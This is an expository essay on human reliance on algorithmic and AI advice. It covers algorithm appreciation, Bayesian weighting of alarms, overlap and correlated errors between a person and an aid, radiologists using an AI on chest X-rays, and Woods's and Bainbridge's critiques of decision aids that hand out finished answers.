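Yaniv's students took advice from other students. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) tested whether people treat a machine differently. They gave everyone the same advice and changed only its label. Each piece of advice was an average of many people's estimates, so the researchers could truthfully attribute it either to those people or to an algorithm. In the first experiment, 202 participants guessed someone's weight from a photograph. The advice was 163 pounds, and the true weight was 164.

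| What participants estimated | Weight of advice, "algorithm" label | Weight of advice, "people" label |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of a person in a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Position of songs in the music chart | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How someone would rate a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |

An average of dozens or hundreds of guesses deserves more weight than any of these figures, so participants underused the advice under both labels, though less so when they thought it came from an algorithm. Logg and colleagues also asked 119 academic researchers, many from a society for the study of judgement and decision making, to predict the result for dating, and on average the researchers predicted the opposite of what happened.

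These results are hard to explain by self-doubt alone. The two groups who guessed weights from the photograph were about equally sure of their first guesses, putting the chance of being within ten pounds at 71 per cent on average, so self-confidence does not explain why one group moved further than the other. Lee and Moray's model can account for the difference, since the label could have raised trust. It is harder to reconcile with the finding, from the same experiment, that participants who were less sure of their first guess did not give the advice noticeably more weight. One possible reason is that each person answered only one question. Some people say they are 80 per cent sure where others with the same doubts would say 60, so comparing different people hides much of what comparing one person's answers to several questions could reveal.

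In a later experiment, 403 people had to estimate an American state's rank by number of departing airline passengers, and chose beforehand whose estimate would determine their bonus. Some chose between an algorithm and another participant, and others between the algorithm and themselves. The preference for the algorithm was weaker among those who could choose themselves. Yaniv's explanation, that people favour their own opinion because they can see the reasons behind it, doesn't cover this case. Participants chose before seeing any information about the state, so they had no answer or reasons yet. They seem to have favoured their own judgement in general.

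Experience had a similar effect. National security professionals who regularly make forecasts relied on algorithmic advice less than lay people did, and their accuracy suffered. The tasks included guessing a person's weight, which professional forecasters have no obvious advantage in, so some of their confidence may have come from skill at other tasks.

Dzindolet and colleagues reported in 2002 that people who had seen an automated aid make mistakes rejected it even though it performed better than they did. In the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, participants tolerated their own mistakes more than the algorithm's, but those who had seen neither their own performance nor the algorithm's chose the algorithm more often than themselves. Mistakes seem to damage trust in a machine more than they damage self-confidence. If so, the difference between trust and self-confidence will shift in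 favour of the person's own judgement even when the person and the machine err equally often.

### Asking a language model for help

*Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (Colombatto, Rintel and Tankelevitch, 2025) used a task closer to the way people use language models. Two hundred American adults planned four events, including a camping trip and a staff retreat. Before planning each event, they rated their confidence in their own planning and in the AI's help from 1 to 7. They could then ask for a plan, generated in advance by GPT-4, and use as much of it as they liked. The researchers measured reliance by how closely the wording of the final plan resembled the AI's.

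Participants asked for the AI's plan 81 per cent of the time. A rise of one standard deviation in confidence in the AI multiplied the odds of asking by about five, while the same rise in self-confidence divided them by about five. Neither effect depended on the other. These results are roughly what we would expect if people subtract self-confidence from trust, as Lee and Moray's operators appeared to do thirty years earlier. Colombatto and colleagues cite 2022 work by Chong and colleagues suggesting that self-confidence matters more than confidence in the AI, but in this study the two mattered about equally for the decision to ask.

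Self-doubt had more to do with whether people asked for the AI's plan than with how much of it they used. More than half of those who asked for it submitted text over 80 per cent similar to the AI's. Lower self-confidence still went with more copying, but a change of one standard deviation shifted the similarity by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. Asking is also not always a sign of doubt, since some people seek advice to share the blame.

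In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) had 27 master's students solve visual puzzles by working out the missing panel of a pattern. The students chose an answer to each puzzle and rated their confidence from 1 to 5 before seeing the AI's answer. They could then change their answer, and could change it again after seeing an explanation. The researchers told the students that the AI had been right about 76 per cent of the time in the past.

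In 206 trials the AI disagreed with the student's first answer. Students adopted the AI's answer 81.8 per cent of the time when they had rated their confidence at 1, and 35.9 per cent of the time when they had rated it at 5. Each extra point of confidence lowered the odds of adopting the AI's answer by about 42 per cent, after the researchers controlled for whether the student and the AI were right.

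This is the most direct evidence for the moderate version of the view, because the researchers measured doubt before the advice could affect it. But the sample is small, with fewer than eight disagreements per student on average, and Cohen and colleagues ran this exploratory analysis afterwards. They also did not manipulate confidence, so the figures show that doubtful students switched more often, but not that making a student doubt herself would make her switch. The strict version has less support, because students abandoned more than a third of the answers they held with the highest confidence in favour of the AI's, though a student could be very sure and still suspect that the AI's answer reflected something she had missed.

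### Doubt that matches one's mistakes

Self-doubt improves decisions only if people doubt themselves when they are wrong. A student who rates her confidence at 2 on the puzzles she gets wrong and at 4 on those she gets right has doubts that track her errors. If she rated every puzzle at 3, she would give up right answers as readily as wrong ones. Lehner's calculation for decision aids shows that whether a person should have the final say depends largely on how well they can tell when they are wrong.

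Comparisons between people suggest that doubt does track error to some extent. Yaniv divided his students by how accurate their first guesses were. The less knowledgeable half gave the advice a weight of 0.33, and the more knowledgeable half 0.20. In his second study, with 48 students, the difference was widest when the adviser's guess was far from the student's own. The more knowledgeable students gave such advice a weight of 0.17, against 0.49 for the less knowledgeable, apparently because they concluded that the adviser was wrong. Overall, the advice reduced the errors of the less knowledgeable group by 27 per cent and those of the more knowledgeable by 6 per cent.

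This seems to conflict with Kruger and Dunning's 1999 finding that the people who do worst on a test overrate themselves the most. But people can doubt themselves more than others do and still doubt themselves too little. If everyone in Yaniv's first study had given the advice 0.17 more weight, the less knowledgeable students' average error would have fallen from 50.7 to 48.1 years, and the others' from 38.9 to 37.8. The less knowledgeable students had more to gain from additional doubt, although the gain was small for both groups. Noise also explains part of Kruger and Dunning's pattern. When people's estimates of their own ability are only loosely related to their scores, those with the lowest scores will on average have guessed too high.

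Self-doubt also does not help people tell good advice from bad. In Yaniv's third study, the computer generated advice by adding years to the student's own guess or subtracting years from it, so that half of the advice pointed away from the truth. Students gave the misleading half less weight than the helpful half, but the less knowledgeable students still gave the misleading advice a weight of about 0.3. Overall, the advice barely improved anyone's accuracy.

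Difficulty can also cause doubt that misleads people. In experiments on advice between people, judges tend to rely too much on advisers when a task is hard and too little when it is easy. Difficulty alone is no reason to take more advice, because a hard question may be just as hard for the adviser. In the formula for the best weight, doubling both P and A leaves the result unchanged. In Cohen and colleagues' second study, however, difficulty did favour the aid. The researchers chose hard puzzles on which the AI was right six times in ten. Students working alone solved only 24.6 per cent of such puzzles, so those who doubted themselves had good reason to. Students who could see the AI's answers got between 53.5 and 60.5 per cent right.

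The aid can also change how confident people feel, so a rating taken after the advice is poor evidence of how much they doubted themselves before it. Colombatto and colleagues cite several experiments in which people were more willing to take advice from human advisers who expressed confidence. That is reasonable only if the adviser is more confident when right than when wrong. Cohen and colleagues tested the effect of showing an AI's confidence to students answering questions from the admission test for American law schools. The language model often gave very high probabilities to wrong answers. Students who saw those probabilities answered 47 per cent of the questions correctly, about the same as the 48.5 per cent for students who saw only the AI's choice. The probabilities also did not make students more likely to agree with the AI when it was right. However, the experiment did not vary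 the AI's tone, and a confident tone may affect people differently from a displayed probability.

Explanations had a clearer effect on confidence. In the study with 27 students, seeing the AI's answer raised accuracy from 37.0 to 49.8 per cent, while average confidence barely changed, from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5. Seeing the explanation then raised confidence to 3.81, but accuracy barely changed, at 48.8 per cent. On the law-school questions, however, a language model's explanations raised accuracy to 72.5 per cent and made students better at rejecting the AI's wrong answers, perhaps because the questions were verbal arguments that a reader could check against the explanation.

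The source of advice also affects how much it raises people's confidence. In the experiment by Logg and colleagues, average confidence rose from 71 to 80 per cent among participants who read that an algorithm had estimated 163 pounds, and from 71 to 75 per cent among those who believed the same figure came from other people. The figure was nearly exact, so the extra confidence was justified, but the participants could not have known that.

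In their second study, Colombatto and colleagues tested how advice affects self-confidence by randomly assigning 146 of 300 people to receive the AI's plan for two of their four events, while the others planned alone. The researchers conclude that receiving advice boosts people's confidence in themselves, but their evidence is thin. After planning, the two groups did not differ in average self-confidence. Confidence afterwards followed confidence beforehand less closely in people who received advice (a slope of 0.68) than in those who didn't (0.79). With equal averages, a flatter slope means that people who started out doubtful ended up somewhat surer than they would have been alone, and people who started out confident ended up somewhat less sure. The effect was only just statistically significant, and it disappeared by the next event, which everyone planned without help.

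If advice does even out people's confidence in this way, confidence becomes a weaker guide to how well they will do. The participants' confidence before planning was fairly well calibrated. More confident participants wrote more complete plans and more often thought of steps that the researchers had secretly deleted from the AI's version. People who received the AI's plan included 18 per cent of the deleted steps, compared with 25 per cent for people who planned alone.

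## The view that advice counts for the information it adds

In Lee and Moray's model, an operator who trusts two alarms equally will use them about equally. But if one alarm has its own sensor at the bottom of the vessel and the other runs off the gauge she has just read, only the first gives her new evidence, even if both have the same record and deserve the same trust.

The informational view starts from this difference. It comes from statistics and decision theory, and it primarily describes what a rational person would do, which may not be what people do. It treats trust as the operator's belief about how accurate the aid is, and self-confidence as her belief about how strong her own evidence is. It adds a new element, *overlap*, which is the extent to which the operator and the aid draw on the same evidence.

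### What an alarm does to the odds

The rational rule is Bayes' rule with a separate factor for each source:

final odds = prior odds × strength of one's own evidence × strength of the advice, given what one already knows

As before, the strength of a piece of evidence is its probability with a fault divided by its probability without one. With F for a fault, E for the operator's own evidence and A for the advice, the rule reads

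P(F | E, A) / P(not F | E, A) = [P(F) / P(not F)] × [P(E | F) / P(E | not F)] × [P(A | E, F) / P(A | E, not F)]

E appears in the last factor as well as the middle one, so the operator needs to know how often the alarm sounds when there is a fault and her gauge shows its current reading. Knowing how often it sounds when there is a fault is not enough.

Suppose there is a fault on 10 per cent of the occasions when she has to decide, so the prior odds are 1 to 9. Her gauge shows a reading that is a third as likely with a fault as without one, which lowers the odds to 1 to 27, a chance of 3.6 per cent. Given the harm a burst vessel would do, opening the valve is worthwhile only if the chance of a fault is above 15 per cent, so on her own evidence she should leave it shut.

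Then the alarm sounds. The aid catches 80 per cent of faults and gives a false alarm 10 per cent of the time when there is no fault, so an alarm is eight times as likely with a fault as without. If the aid has its own sensor, and that sensor's errors are unrelated to the gauge's, she can multiply the odds she already had by eight. The odds of a fault become 8 to 27, a chance of about 23 per cent. She should open the valve, even though more than three times in four she will find that nothing was wrong.

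If the alarm only reads the same gauge, and perhaps has a low setting, the last factor is 1, so the chance stays near 4 per cent. She should leave the valve shut, even though this alarm's record is exactly as good as the other alarm's.

Advice that doesn't overlap with what she knows can still be worthless as a guide to action if she is already nearly certain, because it may change her estimate without changing her decision. An alarm from the independent sensor multiplies her odds of a fault by 8, and silence multiplies them by 2/9 (20 per cent of faults produce silence, against 90 per cent of the occasions without one). If she puts the chance of a fault at 1 per cent before the advice, an alarm raises it only to about 7 per cent, and the valve stays shut. This aid can change her decision only if her own estimate lies between about 2 and 44 per cent. Below that range even an alarm leaves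 the chance under 15 per cent, and above it even silence leaves the chance over 15 per cent.

When an aid shares some of an operator's information, the overlap can make its advice weaker or stronger evidence for her. Suppose the aid averages her gauge with a second sensor. She knows that her gauge is showing a low reading, so if the alarm sounds, the second sensor must be reading very high. The alarm can then be stronger evidence than its record suggests.

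### Asking for less evidence after an alarm

The same rule has an older form in *signal detection theory*, which describes how people tell a signal from noise when the evidence for the two overlaps. The theory separates a person's ability to tell them apart from her *criterion*, which is how much evidence she needs before she reports a signal. Robinson and Sorkin proposed in 1985 that an operator with an alarm should have two criteria. Bartlett and McCarley (2017) explain in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task* that the operator judges her own evidence after the aid gives its verdict, leniently if the alarm sounded and strictly if it did not.

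Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, give the best criterion as the odds against a fault, given the aid's verdict, multiplied by the loss from acting needlessly relative to the loss from missing a fault. In the operator's case the relative loss is 15/85, because acting is worthwhile above a 15 per cent chance of a fault. To turn the criterion into a gauge reading, suppose that readings average 46 bar without a fault and 56 bar with one, and follow a bell curve around each average with a standard deviation of 10 bar. A reading of 40 bar is then a third as likely with a fault as without one, as in the example.

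| Verdict of an aid with its own sensor | Chance of a fault before she looks at the gauge | Strength her own evidence must reach | Gauge reading at which she should act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 10% | 1.6 | 56 bar |
| Alarm | 47% | 0.2 | 35 bar |
| Silence | 2% | 7.1 | 71 bar |

So at 40 bar she should act after an alarm and not otherwise.

Designers often make alarms sensitive because a missed fault costs more than a false alarm. This can make the alarm less useful to the operator. Suppose the designer lowers the setting on the same independent sensor until it catches 98 per cent of faults but also sounds half the time when there is no fault. An alarm then only doubles the odds of a fault, which at 40 bar raises the probability to 7 per cent, too low to act on. Silence is now strong evidence that there is no fault, but at most readings she would have left the valve shut anyway. Under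 the assumptions in the table, a perfectly rational operator would cut the expected cost of her mistakes by slightly more than half with the original setting, compared with working alone, but by only a quarter with the more sensitive one.

The rarer the faults, the larger the share of alarms that are false. If a fault occurs on one occasion in a thousand, fewer than one in a hundred alarms at the original setting will be genuine. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* describes the likely result, a "cry-wolf effect" in which operators begin to ignore the alarm altogether. It also cites Sorkin and Woods's (1985) analysis in *Systems with Human Monitors*, which concludes that an operator with an alarm may do better than an operator alone only if the false alarm rate is fairly low. A perfectly rational operator with unlimited time would never do worse with an alarm, since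 she could always discount it, but real operators have to divide their time between the alarm and other work.

In three studies that Bartlett and McCarley cite, operators moved their criteria in the right direction, demanding less evidence after an alarm and more after silence, but the shifts were smaller than they should have been. These shifts are only weak evidence that people use two criteria, because anyone who tends to agree with the aid, for whatever reason, will show the same pattern.

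Bartlett and McCarley compared people's performance with seven strategies for combining their own judgement with an aid's. Participants judged whether an image of random dots was mainly blue or mainly orange. The dots were split 52 to 48, and an aid that was right 93 per cent of the time gave its own verdict. The strategies ranged from weighting both judgements ideally to tossing a coin whenever they disagreed. Participants' ability to tell mainly blue images from mainly orange ones was closest to what the two least efficient strategies predicted. It made little difference whether the aid gave only a verdict or also showed how strong its evidence was.

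One result fits the rule better. Spain and Bliss, in *The Effects of Automation Expertise and System Confidence on Trust Behaviors*, showed 41 students simulated radar images for one second each and asked whether they contained a target. An aid then gave its confidence that there was one as 75, 50 or 25 per cent, which matched the true rates. With clear images, students reported a target on average in 18.4, 12.5 and 8.2 of the 24 trials at each level, respectively. Whether the researchers had described the aid as highly advanced or obsolete made no significant difference. With poor images, the description did make a significant difference. At 75 per cent confidence, students reported a target on 20.3 trials with the "advanced" aid and 17.8 with the "obsolete" one. The odds formula predicts this, since beliefs about the aid should matter most to people whose own evidence is weak.

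### The marginal value of advice

How much an aid adds depends on the person who uses it. *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration* (Amin, Bennouna and colleagues, 2026) defines the value of a source as how much it would reduce a person's expected loss if she used it perfectly. The *marginal value* of advice is the value of the advice and her own evidence together, minus the value of her own evidence alone.

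Advice can be worth much more when combined with what the decision-maker already knows than it is by itself. In one example, a disease affects one person in a thousand. A doctor and an AI each detect 70 per cent of cases and each wrongly flag 1 per cent of healthy people. If one of them flags the patient and the other's view is unknown, the chance of disease is 6.5 per cent, perhaps too low to justify treatment. If both flag the patient and they rely on different evidence, the chance is 83.1 per cent, so the two flags together change a decision that neither would change alone. If the AI merely repeated the doctor's reasoning, its flag would leave the chance at 6.5 per cent.

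An aid's score on a test taken alone is therefore a poor guide to what it will add. A new version may have improved mainly at spotting what doctors already see. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) measure the addition directly in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-Making*, using past cases whose outcomes are known. They train one algorithm to predict the outcomes from people's decisions alone and another to predict them from those decisions plus the aid's advice, then compare the quality of the choices based on each algorithm's predictions. If the second algorithm does no better, either the advice holds little relevant information or people's decisions already reflect it. In an online experiment, the researchers found that an AI with more to add by this measure improved people's decisions more.

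Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove a limiting case in *Explanations are a Means to an End*. If a person already has all the data that the AI uses, its prediction adds nothing for an ideal reasoner, who could have drawn the same conclusion unaided. This doesn't make most diagnostic aids pointless for a doctor with access to the whole file, because no doctor extracts everything from an X-ray, and an aid that studies the same image may find what she missed. For a real person, advice is redundant only if it repeats what she has already taken from the data, so an operator who doubts her own reading of a gauge can still learn from an alarm on the same gauge.

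### When the person and the aid make the same mistakes

Overlap shows up in estimates as correlated errors: when the person guesses too high, the aid tends to guess too high as well. The formula in the last section for the best weight of advice, P² / (P² + A²), assumed independent errors. If the correlation between the errors is r, it becomes

w = (P² − rPA) / (P² + A² − 2rPA)

where P and A are again the typical sizes of the person's and the adviser's errors. Suppose the person is typically out by 10 bar and the aid by 12.5. With independent errors, she should give the aid a weight of 0.39. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the best weight is exactly zero. With a still higher correlation it is negative, meaning that she should move away from the aid's figure. That sounds perverse, but an aid that makes her own mistakes in exaggerated form shows her which way she has probably erred.

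To apply this formula, she must know how accurate the aid is. In *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty*, Byun and Wilder (2026) ask what she can do if she does not know this. They assume that she can compare the aid's answers with her own as often as she likes but seldom learns the truth. For instance, a scientist can ask a language model to forecast hundreds of experiments but can run only a few. If she knew the aid's accuracy, any advice containing new information would help. Without that knowledge, she wants a rule that improves her estimates on average for every level of accuracy she thinks the aid could have.

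Such a rule exists if two conditions hold. The aid's answers must rise and fall with the truth to at least some minimum degree, and its errors must not be positively correlated with hers. She can then safely give a small weight to the part of the advice that she could not have predicted from her own answer. If the errors may be positively correlated, a safe rule exists only if

γ < δ × s

where γ is the largest covariance between the errors that she thinks possible, δ is the smallest covariance between the advice and the truth, and s is the share of the variation in her own estimates that is noise. (Covariance measures how far two quantities vary together.) Suppose δ is 0.4. If half the variation in her estimates is noise, she can tolerate an error covariance of almost 0.2. If only a tenth of it is noise, she can tolerate less than 0.04. So the better she is, the less shared error she can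 afford, and an expert may reasonably ignore an aid that a novice should use.

Byun and Wilder then found that human and language model errors on forecasting and social science questions were positively correlated. Telling the model to focus on factors that others might have missed reduced the correlation but did not consistently remove it. The errors are probably correlated because language models learn largely from what people have written. Agreement between a person and a language model is therefore weaker confirmation than it appears.

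### Radiologists who counted the same X-ray twice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) ran the most detailed test of whether people combine evidence rationally, in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays from a pool of 324 past patients. For each possible abnormality, the radiologist used a slider to give the probability that it was present and said whether the patient needed treatment or follow-up. The researchers randomly varied whether radiologists also saw an AI's probability and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, which included the treating doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI, CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 X-rays and used only the image, as the researchers told the participants.

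Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists. By this standard, the AI was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. Seeing the AI's probabilities reduced the average gap between the radiologists' answers and the AI's by 18.3 per cent, but it did not bring their answers closer to the specialists' on average.

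The average combines gains in some cases with losses in others. The AI helped when it was confident that an abnormality was absent, and when the radiologist had been unsure without it. It made the answers worse when it was uncertain, and when the radiologist had been confident without it that nothing was wrong. A rational radiologist who knew how the AI worked would not have done worse with it in any of these groups, because she could have given it no weight.

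To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used the odds formula in logarithms, which turns the multiplication into addition, and let each source have its own weight:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the advice) + d × log(odds on one's own evidence)

A rational reader has b and d equal to 1, and judges the strength of the advice in the light of what she has seen. The version that best described the radiologists had b = 0.26 and d = 0.88, and took the strength of the advice as if the AI and the radiologist had looked at different evidence. Versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap fitted significantly worse. So the radiologists made two mistakes. They gave the AI too little weight relative to their own judgement, as Yaniv's students did with their advisers, and they overlooked the fact that they and the AI had studied the same X-ray. (A b of 0.26 is not a weight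 of advice of 0.26. It is a power to which the strength of the advice is raised.)

If the reactor operator used these weights, an alarm would raise her estimate from 3.6 per cent to about 9 per cent, whichever sensor it used. With an independent sensor, the right answer is 23 per cent, so she would wrongly leave the valve shut. With the same gauge, the right answer is still 3.6 per cent, so she would have raised her estimate for no reason.

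Giving advice too little weight can't by itself explain why the AI did harm. A person who only underweights advice moves in the right direction but not far enough, so any change of decision is an improvement. A person who overlooks the overlap between the advice and what they already know can move in the wrong direction. Suppose that one patient in ten has a condition, a radiologist sees a marked shadow on the image, and the AI reports a 30 per cent chance. That is well above the usual 10 per cent, so it looks like a reason for more concern. But the AI's figure already takes the shadow into account, and if that figure is usually 60 per cent for such shadows, 30 per cent is a reason for less concern.

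The researchers grouped the readings by how overlooking the overlap would affect a reader's revision, and measured the AI's effect in each group. Across all groups, answers differed from the specialists' verdict by an average of 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Revision if the reader overlooks the overlap | Share of readings | Change in distance from the specialists' verdict when the reader saw the AI |
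|---|---|---|
| Right direction, not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 |
| Right direction, too far | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The gains in the first row and the losses in the other two roughly cancel out, which is why the average did not change.

Radiologists lowered their probabilities when the AI was confident that nothing was wrong. This doesn't fit another explanation the researchers considered, that radiologists fear being blamed for a missed diagnosis and so revise their probabilities only upwards. The researchers leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from false beliefs about the AI. If the beliefs were false, better information might correct them. The model also describes an average radiologist, and 48 per cent of the radiologists improved with the AI.

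The five specialists whose judgment served as the standard had only the X-ray and the patient's history, so if the AI picked up something real that such doctors miss, it would count as an error.

### How much harm overlooked overlap can do

Amin and colleagues use a simple model to study the consequences of this mistake. The person and the aid each have some of many small pieces of evidence, and the overlap is the share of the aid's pieces that the person already has. She knows how accurate the aid is but treats its evidence as entirely separate from hers, so she counts the shared pieces twice.

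If the overlap is below one half, the aid always helps her, however weak it is. Above one half, a weak aid harms her and only a sufficiently strong one helps. Suppose that her prior expectation is as precise as her own evidence, and that the aid has half as much evidence as she has. Without the aid, her expected squared error is 0.500. With an overlap of 20 per cent, ideal use of the advice would reduce the error to 0.430, and double counting leaves it only slightly higher, at 0.432. With an overlap of 80 per cent, ideal use would reduce it only to 0.493, and double counting raises it to 0.528, which is worse than if she had never seen the advice.

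Under this model, better AI will not necessarily solve the problem. As an aid improves by gathering more evidence from the same sources, it collects evidence people already have and evidence they lack in roughly constant proportions, so the overlap stays about the same. The overlap changes only if the aid gains a new kind of source, such as another sensor, or if people change what they attend to. Amin and colleagues suggest training aids to predict what people miss instead of what they already know.

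The person in the model gives the advice its full weight, whereas the radiologists gave it about a quarter. Someone who underweights advice also counts the shared evidence less, so the radiologists' caution probably limited the damage from ignoring the overlap. If so, persuading people to give an AI more weight without teaching them about overlap could make their decisions worse when the AI mostly repeats what they know.

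### When the person knows what the aid cannot

One can also apply the odds formula in reverse, starting from the aid's odds and multiplying them by the strength of the person's evidence, given what the aid has already used. The person then contributes most when she has evidence that the aid lacks.

In the radiology experiment, the clinical history was such evidence. A cloudy patch on an X-ray may be fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pus from pneumonia is more likely, but without a cough, blood and therefore cancer become more likely. CheXpert used only the X-ray. Radiologists who saw the history came 4.0 per cent closer to the specialists' verdicts than those who did not. This gain was modest but statistically significant, and the AI's probabilities had not produced a significant gain. The history helped about as much with the AI as without it.

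A person may also know something about the aid itself. If a fitter has told the reactor operator that the bottom sensor sticks, she knows no more about the pressure, but she has reason to give an alarm less weight. Suppose the sticking sensor sounds an alarm in half of the cases without a fault and still catches 80 per cent of faults. An alarm now multiplies her odds of a fault by 1.6 instead of 8, and the chance of a fault rises to between 5 and 6 per cent, so she should leave the valve shut. Someone who looked only at the aid's official record would call this disuse.

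To use her private knowledge well, she has to know what the aid already accounts for. If its designers had allowed for the sticking sensor, her adjustment would correct for it twice. The radiologists knew that the AI used only the image, but a person who asks a language model for advice often doesn't know what information it used, and cannot easily tell whether its answer already reflects the consideration they have in mind.

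### Suspecting evidence and suspecting concealment

An operator may suspect that the aid knows more than she does. That suspicion gives her a reason to follow its advice if she thinks "it may have a sensor I can't see", but a reason to be wary of the advice if she thinks "it isn't telling me everything".

Psychologists use the word *suspicion* only for wary doubt. *The Construct of State-Level Suspicion* (Bobko, Barelka and Hirshfield, 2014) reviews research on suspicion in fields from marketing to neurology and defines it as three things occurring together: uncertainty, extra mental effort, such as looking for other explanations of something that doesn't fit, and a perception that the other party may have intentions, perhaps bad ones. An operator who merely wonders about an unseen sensor is uncertain but sees no intent, so she isn't suspicious in this sense. People can be suspicious of a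 machine that has no intentions of its own, because they may suspect its maker or an intruder who has tampered with it.

Suspicion is also different from distrust. An operator can distrust an alarm because it is badly made, without thinking that anyone means to mislead her. Bobko and colleagues propose a model in which trust inhibits suspicion and distrust can trigger it. They leave its propositions for others to test, so the model does not establish how often people reject a machine's advice because they are suspicious of it rather than because they think it is inaccurate.

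In the odds formula, suspicion means allowing that the advice may depend on what the adviser wants the person to do, as well as on the evidence. Suppose the operator suspects that the alarm's maker pays a penalty for every stoppage, and has programmed the aid to suppress half of its alarms at random. The aid would then sound for 40 per cent of faults and on 5 per cent of the occasions without one. It would still be eight times as likely to sound with a fault as without, so she should take an alarm as seriously as before. But silence should reassure her less. If her own evidence puts the chance of a fault at 25 per cent, silence from an aid that suppresses nothing lowers it to 7 per cent, and she can leave the valve shut. Silence from the suppressed alarm lowers it only to 17 per cent, and she should open the valve even though no alarm has sounded.

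She can do this calculation only because she has guessed exactly how the aid misleads her. A suspicious person usually has no such guess. She may not even be sure that the advice points towards the truth more often than away from it, which was the first of Byun and Wilder's conditions for safely using an aid of unknown quality. She can then only set the advice aside or check it, and in a reactor emergency she may not have time to check.

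## The view that ready-made answers weaken the person responsible

The odds formula assumes that the operator has her own judgement to combine with the advice. Bainbridge and Woods argued in the 1980s that an aid that supplies finished answers can weaken that judgement while leaving her responsible for the outcome. If they are right, designers who ask how to get people to accept good advice are starting too late, because the aid's design has already determined how much thinking the person does before there is any advice to accept.

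### A person between the machine and the world

Woods, in *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), describes a hypothetical computer consultant, much like the expert systems that companies were then building. The user starts a session, and the machine prompts for the data it needs. It then gives a solution, with a justification if the user asks for one and the program can produce it. The user either acts on the solution or overrides it. The builders judge the machine by whether its solutions are usually correct.

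When designers automate the reasoning, the user still has to collect the data and carry out the decision. Designing the screen then becomes a matter of how to "use the human as an interface between the machine and its environment". The machine controls the data gathering, and the user has to filter out its bad solutions with little help from the design.

Woods quotes a complaint about programs that lay out integrated circuits. The program keeps the engineer out of the work, then stops with five wires unconnected and leaves those to him. He doesn't know why the program put the other parts where it did, so he has to rethink the problem from the beginning.

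Even accepting the machine's solution is difficult, because an imperfect machine usually gives a list of possible diagnoses with a score for each. The user must decide whether to act on the diagnosis with the highest score or on a lower-scoring one that would be more dangerous to miss. The scores often show only an order, so 0.8 means "more likely than 0.4" but not "twice as likely", although the display makes them look like ordinary quantities. The reactor operator could work out what to do after an alarm because she knew the alarm was eight times as likely with a fault as without one, which she could not have learned from a ranking.

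### The bind between responsibility and authority

The user in Woods's example is responsible for what happens and has the right to override the machine, but Woods doubted that this right means much in practice. He called the position of someone who can only accept or reject the machine's output a responsibility/authority double-bind, and he expected people to respond in one of two ways. Some would always reject the output, finding or inventing reasons to think it unreliable if necessary. Others would never overrule it, because the consequences for them would be too serious if they overrode the computer and were wrong.

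A short calculation shows how both habits can come from the same source. Let q be the chance, in the operator's opinion, that a recommendation is wrong. Let F be what it costs her to follow a wrong recommendation, and R what it costs her to overrule a right one, with blame included in both. Overruling is the better choice for her only if

q × F > (1 − q) × R, which is the same as q > R / (R + F)

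If a plant worker's managers treat a mistaken override as nine times as serious as a mistaken acceptance, she should overrule a recommendation only when she thinks it is more than 90 per cent likely to be wrong, which will seldom happen. If they instead blame her nine times as much for following a wrong recommendation as for overruling a right one, the threshold drops to 10 per cent, and she has reason to reject an aid that she believes is right four times in five. Her opinion of the aid can be the same in both cases, so trust alone would not explain why her decisions differ.

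People who refer a problem to a human specialist usually avoid the bind because the specialist takes over both authority and responsibility for the case, whereas a computer consultant gets much of the authority and none of the responsibility. According to Woods, other researchers had already seen the bind with simpler decision aids and in industrial plants whose owners had automated the controls without rethinking the operator's job. He did not give figures for how often it occurs. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) later gave these double binds their own section in its discussion of the conflicts practitioners face.

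### Refusal as a symptom

Builders of medical expert systems in the early 1980s found that doctors often did not follow the advice of programs that performed well. The builders tended to treat accuracy and acceptance as separate problems, and looked for ways to make the programs more acceptable to doctors. One proposal was to bundle a program with something doctors already wanted, such as a tool for writing standard reports. Another was to let doctors enter the facts they considered important, even if the program did not use them.

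Woods thought refusal was very often a sign that the machine and the person were working together badly. For example, the operator who has heard from the fitter that the bottom sensor sticks can't tell the aid about it if the aid asks only its own questions. She can either act on a recommendation that doesn't account for the faulty sensor or reject it, and a designer who counts rejections will record her as a reluctant user. Letting her type the fact into a box that the program doesn't use would make her feel better without improving the decision.

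Woods also drew on studies by Alty and Coombs of people seeking help from a university's computing advisers. In the unsatisfactory meetings, the adviser took control, asked for particular facts and then announced a solution with little explanation. This usually solved a problem, but often not the one the user had. In the better meetings, an experienced user and a specialist shared control and worked out together what the problem was. The comparison is suggestive, but these experienced users might have got more out of any adviser.

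The alternative is to treat the machine's output as evidence or testimony instead of a solution to accept or reject. The operator can then weigh the strength of that evidence against her gauge and the fitter's warning, and leave the valve shut without defying anyone. Woods took this idea from the models of two decision makers in series behind the informational view. He added that the machine should help with the steps before the decision by answering questions such as what would happen if she opened the valve, what the side effects would be, and what else could produce this reading. In his scheme the machine consultant is a member of the operator's staff, and she remains in charge.

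He thought it reasonable to let a machine decide alone where a place is too dangerous for people. Where people make mistakes because they are inconsistent or forgetful, he thought it may help to have a machine do the same job in parallel. He objected to designers who notice that human diagnosis is poor and build a diagnosing machine without asking which part of the work goes wrong. If experts settle too early on one explanation, for example, a machine that offers a single explanation of its own could make matters worse.

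### Advice that gives no practice

Bainbridge thought that operators who follow advice get no practice in being "intelligent", and that they react more slowly and in a less integrated way than operators who can work out the sequence of actions themselves. An operator who has deduced that a pump is failing presumably knows what to expect next, while one who follows the machine has to wait for each instruction.

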